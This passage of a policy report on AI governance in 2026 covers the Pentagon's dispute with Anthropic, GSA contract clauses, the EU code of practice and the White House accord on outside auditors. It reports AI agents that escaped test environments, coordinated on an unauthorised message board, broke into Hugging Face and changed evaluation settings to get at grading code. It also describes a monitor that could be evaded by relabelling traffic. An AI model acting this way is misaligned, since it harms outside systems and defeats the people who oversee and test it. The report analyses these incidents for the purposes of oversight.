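Michael told CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the lawsuits, in which the two sides argued about only two banned uses, and with RedState's report that Anthropic permits weapons development.

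### What other developers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. His January instruction covered every AI contract, so any new agreement with OpenAI, Google or xAI should include the "any lawful use" term unless the Pentagon made an exception.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memorandum to his staff that later leaked. He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so his opinion should carry somewhat less weight. A developer could also use such a layer to limit military use. It would accept any lawful use in the contract and rely on the model's refusals, or on filters around the model, to prevent the worst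 applications. The Pentagon might prefer this because no company would have a contractual right to object. But officers would discover a restriction only when the model refused a request, whereas they could read Anthropic's two bans in advance.

By June the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors, MeriTalk reports, and was putting OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini onto its classified networks. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* quotes Michael saying that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI supplier and never would be again. The shift to several suppliers will probably weaken developers' bargaining position more than either ruling does. Anthropic could resist for months partly because its models were already inside classified systems and hard to replace. Once several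 companies' models can do the same job there, a refusal by any one company will matter much less.

The clearest change in a developer's restrictions was Anthropic's offer to drop all of them except the two bans. Anthropic made that offer during ordinary bargaining, before Hegseth threatened it. The ultimatum and the designations got the Pentagon no further concessions, but they may have influenced other companies. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned in a brief that the measures would discourage professionals from discussing the technology's risks. Staff at OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity, while their employers were taking over some of its work.

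### Rules for civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, set the general rules for federal AI purchasing in 2025. Its memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to complete an impact assessment for some uses of AI, and M-25-22 covers purchasing, including a preference for American systems. In July President Trump ordered agencies not to buy models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas". In December the budget office issued guidance that requires AI contractors to document and disclose more about their models, and told agencies to revise their purchasing policies accordingly.

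The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, published a draft of a standard AI contract clause on 6 March 2026, a week after it had suspended all Anthropic models from its own AI platform. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given civilian agencies terms close to those the Pentagon wanted. Agencies could have used a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not have refused a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms set by the supplier.

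The draft had two large gaps. First, it did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, yet developers create many refusals through training. Presumably, a supplier would have had to switch off its filters and waive its usage policy, but the model would still have refused whatever it was trained to refuse. Second, the parties could agree to change the section on refusals for a particular order, so an agency that wanted a developer's safeguards could have kept them by negotiating such a change.

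After industry complained, GSA published a much narrower version on 17 June. The comparison below uses GSA's March text and two law firms' accounts of the redraft, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*.

| Subject | March draft | June redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for common products such as word processors |
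| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of work in the contract |
| Product limits | No refusals based on the supplier's discretionary policies | Use only of commercially available features and functions |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited | Suppliers must use American models as much as possible |
| Political neutrality | Required, with diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma | Required, without that example |
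| Breach of the neutrality rules | Supplier pays to remove the system if the agency cancels | The same, but only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem |

The new licence gives the government substantially narrower rights. An agency that buys a model to summarise tax forms could not use it for surveillance merely because surveillance was lawful, and it would get the commercial product with its usual functions. Venable welcomed the change but warned that other parts of the clause could still give the government onerous control over suppliers' systems. GSA took comments on the redraft until 3 August, and the clause remains a proposal.

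The industry succeeded with GSA where Anthropic had failed with the Pentagon. Many companies objected to the same document through a public process, so none had to object alone. GSA had less reason to insist, since few civilian agencies could argue that a chatbot's refusal would cost lives. It was also proposing a rule for the whole market, so the agencies it serves would have suffered if suppliers had decided that federal sales were not worth the trouble.

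### Purchasing that demands safeguards

The March draft would also have imposed some safeguards. Suppliers would have had to report security incidents within 72 hours and give officials a way to oversee and interrupt the system. They would also have had to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened the service's safety guardrails, although GSA reserved the right to ignore the policies behind those guardrails. Agencies could have run their own tests, including safety tests, at any time and stopped using a system until the supplier fixed its faults.

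Checking whether a supplier has removed a safeguard is easier than checking whether it has added a good one. An official who wants no refusals can submit a few hundred requests and count how many the model declines. Testing whether a model will help build a biological weapon requires specialists who can spend weeks trying to make it do so. Most purchasing departments don't employ such specialists, although they could ask CAISI for its results. Suppliers may therefore comply quickly when a buyer demands fewer safeguards but provide only paperwork when it demands more.

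In 2026, California turned to vendor certification, which uses the state's purchasing power to reward companies that vouch for their safeguards. This is the reverse of what the Pentagon did. But chemical companies in the Responsible Care program also vouched for themselves, with no clear benefit. A certificate would be more credible if the state tested some of the certified products and cancelled contracts when a supplier's claims proved false.

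Some safeguards make less sense when the customer is a government. Developers block many questions about viruses because they cannot tell a vaccine researcher from a terrorist. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is a known customer with a good reason to ask, so removing that safeguard for its scientists probably made the public safer. Anthropic's two bans, however, were meant to limit what the customer itself might do, and confirming the customer's identity does not reduce that risk.

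A developer can remove a safeguard from a government's version of a model without changing the versions others use. Anthropic wrote separate terms for Claude Gov, and the public version kept its stricter rules throughout the dispute. Likewise, if an agency pays for better protection in a model that only its staff use, the developer has no obligation to give the public the same protection. A purchasing rule would do more for public safety if it required suppliers to meet the standard in every version they sell, though more developers might then turn down the contract.

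## The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The EU's code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. Companies that refuse to sign it must show compliance another way.

### The law behind the code

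Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

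The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only five to 15 companies would face the extra duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier.

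These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year in between as a grace period for companies to work with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) sets out the four articles that give the Commission its main powers.

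| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a company to meet its duties or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The 3% limit is the higher one for a company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million, while California can seek at most $1 million under SB 53. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

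The Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue with the company before it issues an order under Article 93. The company can offer commitments in that dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding. The White House commitments of 2023 had no mechanism for making a company's promises legally binding.

The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That certainty is limited, because under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Signatories are still subject to the law, whereas in Segerson and Miceli's model, signing a voluntary agreement averts it.

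### What a signatory of the safety chapter promises

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. That last chapter contains ten commitments, divided into detailed measures (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

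A signatory starts by writing a safety framework. It must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It describes the safeguards that each tier requires and estimates when one of its models will reach a higher tier. The company must also look for other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.

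The company then assesses the model against the framework. It runs tests, works out how the model could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. It has to add a safety margin because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may get round its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment before it continues to develop, release or use the model.

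This is close to the central promise of the Seoul commitments. The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it now has to justify that decision in detail to an authority that can fine it.

Signatories must also set a security goal that covers insiders and outside criminals. The code describes the outside threat as roughly ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the attack. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download.

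#### Outside evaluators

Independent external evaluators must also assess the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

The first exception is fairly strict. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm. A developer's new flagship model will rarely qualify. The second exception is easier to abuse, because a company may fail to attract suitable evaluators if it offers them too little time or money. The company must explain to the AI Office why it used an exception, so officials can object, though possibly only after the release.

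After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model meets the "similarly safe" test. Signatories cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms protect evaluators better than the White House commitments did.

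#### Reports to the AI Office

| What the AI Office receives | When |
|---|---|
| The full safety framework | Within five business days of the company approving it |
| A Model Report, which explains why the company considers the risk acceptable | By the day of release |
| An updated report on the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| A first report on a serious incident | Two to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement |
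| A final incident report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Details of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards | On request |

The Model Report must include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Random samples make it harder for a company to show officials only its best examples. The company can redact the report only where national security law requires it. An American developer might therefore have to leave out results from a classified government test.

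The deadline for a company's first report on an incident depends on the harm. The company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to file one.

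The AI Office does not approve models before release. It may first see a company's risk assessment on launch day. If it believes the company is acting in good faith, it can let the company send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided the company submits a shorter interim version without delay. AISI and CAISI have far weaker legal powers but often test models before release. The European system relies more on companies' fear of what officials might do after reading the report.

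### Nine months of drafting

The Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting, and they worked on the safety chapter for nine months. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. They included developers, small businesses, academics, safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups.

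Stakeholders sent comments on the code, but the chairs wrote the text and the Commission decided whether it was adequate. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, overstated the stakeholders' role when she called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", in remarks reported by ASIS International. The drafting was more open than the negotiations over the White House commitments, but it was not the shared decision-making that Ansell and Gash call collaborative governance.

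The European Commission released the first draft, which was deliberately general, in November 2024. It arranged the commitments into measures, sub-measures and performance indicators, which would have given officials something specific to check. In March, the European Commission (2025) published the third draft, which dropped the indicators and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. That draft had 16 commitments on systemic risk, compared with ten in the final version.

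The code did not necessarily become weaker when the number of commitments fell, because a single commitment can contain many duties. The loss of the indicators probably matters more. The final text relies heavily on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", and vague wording made it hard for researchers to score the White House commitments. But a fixed indicator could soon have become outdated, or encouraged companies to do only what it measured.

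In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties for two years. Digital rights groups had objected during the drafting that companies would not have to assess every model for discrimination. The final text mentions discrimination as a risk to consider but leaves it out of the four risks that companies must assess. The chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" but did not say whether these had favoured companies or civil society groups. They also asked the Commission to review the code regularly, perhaps every two years.

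### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as many small firms to which the safety chapter probably does not apply. Five of the six most important frontier developers accepted the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer is on the list, although the Act applies to Chinese companies that offer models in Europe.

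xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said at the time that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about the detail, since Article 55 does not itself set a five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach or require companies to forecast their models' capabilities. But refusing does little to reduce uncertainty, because Meta still has to meet the duties in Article 55 and now has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

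The refusal had no immediate consequences for Meta, because the Commission could not punish a company for declining a voluntary code. By the tests set out earlier, the code resembles a network, while the Act is a hierarchy. Signing probably appealed to companies because it offered an easier relationship with a regulator they could not avoid.

### The AI Office starts to use its powers

Before enforcement began, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found the office's supervision very cooperative during the grace period.

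The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

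OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's break-ins by their AI agents. The office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). This is the clearest example so far of the law supporting voluntary cooperation. British MPs, by contrast, could only suggest publicly naming uncooperative developers.

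#### What companies reported

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's first incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also filed a report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission would not say when it received that report, although Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

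The system also missed an attack by OpenAI agents in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Researchers revealed the attack in September, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the rules, because the Act does not clearly define how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it, and the code's five-day deadline starts only when the company learns that its model was involved.

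Virkkunen said in November that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, better monitoring inside the companies would help more than stricter deadlines, because a developer cannot report an attack it has not noticed.

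On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

#### Does the Act cover testing?

The Commission may open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

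The companies' best defence may be that the incidents happened during testing. The Act exempts research activities, and four members of the European Parliament, including its lead negotiator on the Act, Brando Benifei, argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, disagrees. He told AFP that the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

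Suppose a developer tests a model it has never offered in Europe at a site in California, and the model breaks into the computer systems of a hospital in Lyon. If the exemption covers the whole test, the AI Act may give the Commission no power over the developer, although other laws might apply. If the exemption covers only research that stays inside the laboratory, the Commission could treat the escape as a failure to assess and reduce risk.

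The code covers development before release more clearly than the Act does, because its signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life. A voluntary code cannot extend the law, but OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that rules they had accepted did not apply to the most serious accidents so far.

#### Staff, access and politics

The AI Office is small for this work. It had about 125 staff in October 2026, according to AFP. Agence Europe had earlier put the total at 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. The code's chairs had recommended 100 people for AI safety alone, about the number of technical staff at AISI. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission announced another 38 staff and a confidential whistleblower tool as enforcement began.

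European officials have also had trouble getting access to the models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, but AFP reported that American export controls had delayed the EU's testing of Mythos by months. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can now fine a developer for refusing access, but if export controls were the reason for the refusal, the developer might have to break American law to comply.

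Fines also carry a political risk. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Cautious enforcement might avoid a dispute with Washington, but the threat of enforcement would weaken if companies concluded that the Commission was afraid to use its powers. Before August, researchers and campaigners warned in an open letter that the system's credibility depended on using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

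The EU has amended the Act without postponing the rules for model providers. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Frontier developers therefore got less relief than many other companies, although the Commission shelved separate rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable for harm.

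### Copying company practice or raising it

The code clearly borrowed from the companies, several of which already had frameworks that matched safeguards to capability thresholds. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the code with common features of company policies and California's SB 53, which suggests that the three are broadly compatible.

But the code asks for more than companies had been doing in several areas:

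- **Insiders:** The security goal must cover insiders, including senior researchers. Anthropic had narrowed its own standard to exclude sophisticated insiders two months before the code appeared.
- **Internal audit:** In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared company policies with the code. Anthropic's audits covered its security programme and reported to management, while the code wants someone to assure the board that the whole system for managing systemic risk is adequate.
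- **Disclosure:** The AI Office gets the unredacted framework and detailed test results. The White House commitments required only public reports.

Some of these demands were unfamiliar, and companies may have needed help meeting them. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how to divide responsibility for risk within a company. It drew on practices in other safety-critical industries and included a checklist.

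It is harder to show that the code changed companies' behaviour. Google DeepMind added its threshold for large-scale manipulation two months after the code made manipulation one of its four compulsory risks. The timing is consistent with the code's influence, but the company gave other reasons for the revision. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 was a more direct response, since the company wrote it partly to explain how its practices fit the code.

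Signing the code did not immediately bring every developer's public framework up to its standard. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Meta's framework had capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and conditions for halting release, although Meta had refused to sign the code. Amazon and xAI had accepted the safety chapter, but their frameworks each lacked at least one of these three elements. Both companies may have given the AI Office fuller versions, which the law requires it to treat as confidential. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

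The AI Office can compare a company's public policy with its confidential one, but it cannot easily tell whether either describes what the company does. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted the EU to develop the ability to check claims about matters such as test results and computing power.

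Anthropic has dropped its unconditional promise to pause, but as a signatory of the code it still promises to proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. The two positions are compatible if a risk can become acceptable because a careless rival is about to create it anyway. Under the code, each company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the AI Office will have to decide whether to accept that reasoning.

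## The White House accord of 2026 and outside auditors

In the summer of 2026, American developers' AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The European Commission responded with legal demands for information, and President Trump with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He signed it on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promises to let an outsider check whether its safety controls work. Under the 2023 promises, outside experts mainly tested models, so the accord extends outside scrutiny to the companies themselves.

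### The break-ins

In July, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

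On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026). Safety frameworks depend on test results, and a low score for a dangerous capability means little if the model could change the test's settings. Anthropic disclosed break-ins of its own, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Meta disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its environment.

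Testing finished models before release, as CAISI does, would probably not have prevented these incidents, because the weaknesses lay in how the companies contained and monitored their agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, which reveal little about a developer's internal systems.

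On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the attacks (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An auditor with permission to interview staff might have heard those warnings in time.

### Four layers of control

The text of the accord fits on one page. Each company promises to:

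- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking into other systems
- empower an internal team to check that the controls work and get faults fixed
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from these teams and the auditor, and ensure that the company fixes any problems

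Suppose a company's internal controls include software that alerts staff when an agent in a test tries to reach the internet. The internal team checks that the software raises the alarm and that somebody responds, and the outside auditor repeats the check independently. If the alarm fails, the board committee hears about it and makes sure managers fix it.

The accord is broader than the executive order of June 2026. It applies to models during training as well as around the time of release, and its controls must cover biological and chemical threats, while the order's threshold concerns only cyber capability.

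But in the text that The Western Journal reproduces, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer designs its software to monitor one in every hundred agents, and it does so, an auditor could truthfully report that it is operating as intended. The accord does not require anyone outside the company to judge whether that is enough monitoring.

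### What the accord leaves out

The September text had no deadlines. Business Standard notes that it also provided for no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The signers do not have to publish what their auditors find. Duball adds in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce the promises.

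The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they will help decide what counts as passing their own audits. This is shared governance in Provan and Kenis's sense, though most of the six companies are rivals.

On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committees is weaker. Each company "will aim" to hold a committee meeting by the end of January to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

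These dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can ask in January whether each company has an auditor and who it is. But the accord sets no date for the audits themselves, as Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and receive no findings for a year. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company has to choose its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will use.

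Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, wrote the Pentagon memorandum that described Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The task force has no announced power to punish a signer, but Anthropic has to discuss its safety controls with an official who was calling it a risk two weeks before the December meeting.

### Who wrote it

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for the accord to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg talked to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at the dinner about concerns over AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles that the main companies could accept, and circulated a draft. Huang helped bring in the other companies.

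Meta had refused to sign the European code, which involves both outside evaluators and reports to a regulator. Meta's chief executive then drafted an American text that includes an outside auditor but no regulator. Meta may object more to official supervision than to outside scrutiny, though it is also likely to find an auditor it picks itself easier to accept.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They faced no visible penalty. Microsoft and Amazon had signed both the 2023 promises and the European code, so the lack of their signatures here is not strong evidence that they oppose outside checks.

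The accord was a network by the tests described earlier. A company started it, companies negotiated its terms, and any company could refuse without penalty. The government mainly provided the occasion and publicity until December, when officials began to press for dates.

### A start, or a substitute for law

The accord's endorsers disagreed about how much it had achieved. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called it a start, and Amodei told reporters that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Basu contrasts Amodei's caution with the reaction of Trump adviser David Sacks, who treated the matter as largely settled and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

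In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia, whom they also quote, was more sceptical about relying on self-policing, because the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve.

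Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the same reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Liability has an advantage over the accord because a developer that must pay for any damage its agents cause has a reason to prevent break-ins, whether or not it signed anything. Officials also don't have to write a standard in advance.

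Courts may soon test this. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, whose plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that it too might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". That unpredictability weakens the incentive, because a company can't easily decide how much to spend avoiding a loss it can't estimate.

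Liability can also make audits harder. Charnock and colleagues note that courts may compel disclosure of board minutes and incident reports once a company has shared them with an evaluator. A company that expects lawsuits may therefore withhold its most damaging evidence from the auditor. Congress could reduce this conflict by protecting some audit material from use in court, but that would make it harder for victims to prove their cases.

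### What makes an audit worth having

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit strictly, as a review in which an outside expert with deep and secure access to non-public information verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, based on how much confidence an audit justifies.

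| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some related documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Several systems in more depth, internal records, staff from different teams | Problems outside the sampled areas, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
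| 3, high | Several years | All models and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus checks on computer hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as an early goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, but a company the size of Google could easily afford any of them. Secrecy and staff time are bigger obstacles.

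The accord doesn't specify a level. A company could hire a firm to spend three weeks on its main public chatbot and still claim to have used an external auditor. Such an audit would probably have missed the cause of the Hugging Face attack, which was how OpenAI handled agents in an internal test. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but people draw the wrong conclusion about the whole.

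#### Access and competence

METR's first assessment inside Anthropic, in March 2026, illustrates the value of access. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. The monitor covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An agent could change a single setting to relabel its traffic and avoid the monitor. METR described some of the weaknesses it found as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

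Auditors also learn more if they can examine a model at several points in its training. Charnock and colleagues cite research that found that, during one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 said it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. Other research suggests that a model can learn to hide such reasoning or phrase it innocently. An auditor who saw only the finished model might then find nothing wrong.

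A competent auditor does more than repeat the developer's tests. Anthropic's automated evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in a model known as "Hacker-Opus", although the model showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An auditor who reran the same evaluations would also have missed the misalignment.

Few organisations have people who can do this work, and six companies must hire an auditor by the end of December. Some may hire large accounting or consulting firms, which know how to audit a process but may not know how an AI agent could get round it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a lead auditor could subcontract specialists in fields such as biosafety, which would help if those specialists were available.

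#### Independence and a standard

When the audited company pays, the auditor has a reason to please it. An auditor with five clients that each pay $1 million would lose a fifth of its income if it offended one and that client left. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who rely on a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and want staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. At level 3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

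The accord requires an "independent" auditor but does not define independence, and each company hires its own auditor. One solution would be for all signers to pay into a fund that assigned each of them an auditor, so that companies could no longer choose a lenient one.

Brundage and colleagues think private organisations should do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Spreading the work also prevents any one body from holding all the power over AI. But they want public authorities to set minimum requirements, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones, much as happens in financial auditing. The accord includes private auditing but not these public roles.

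#### Freedom to publish

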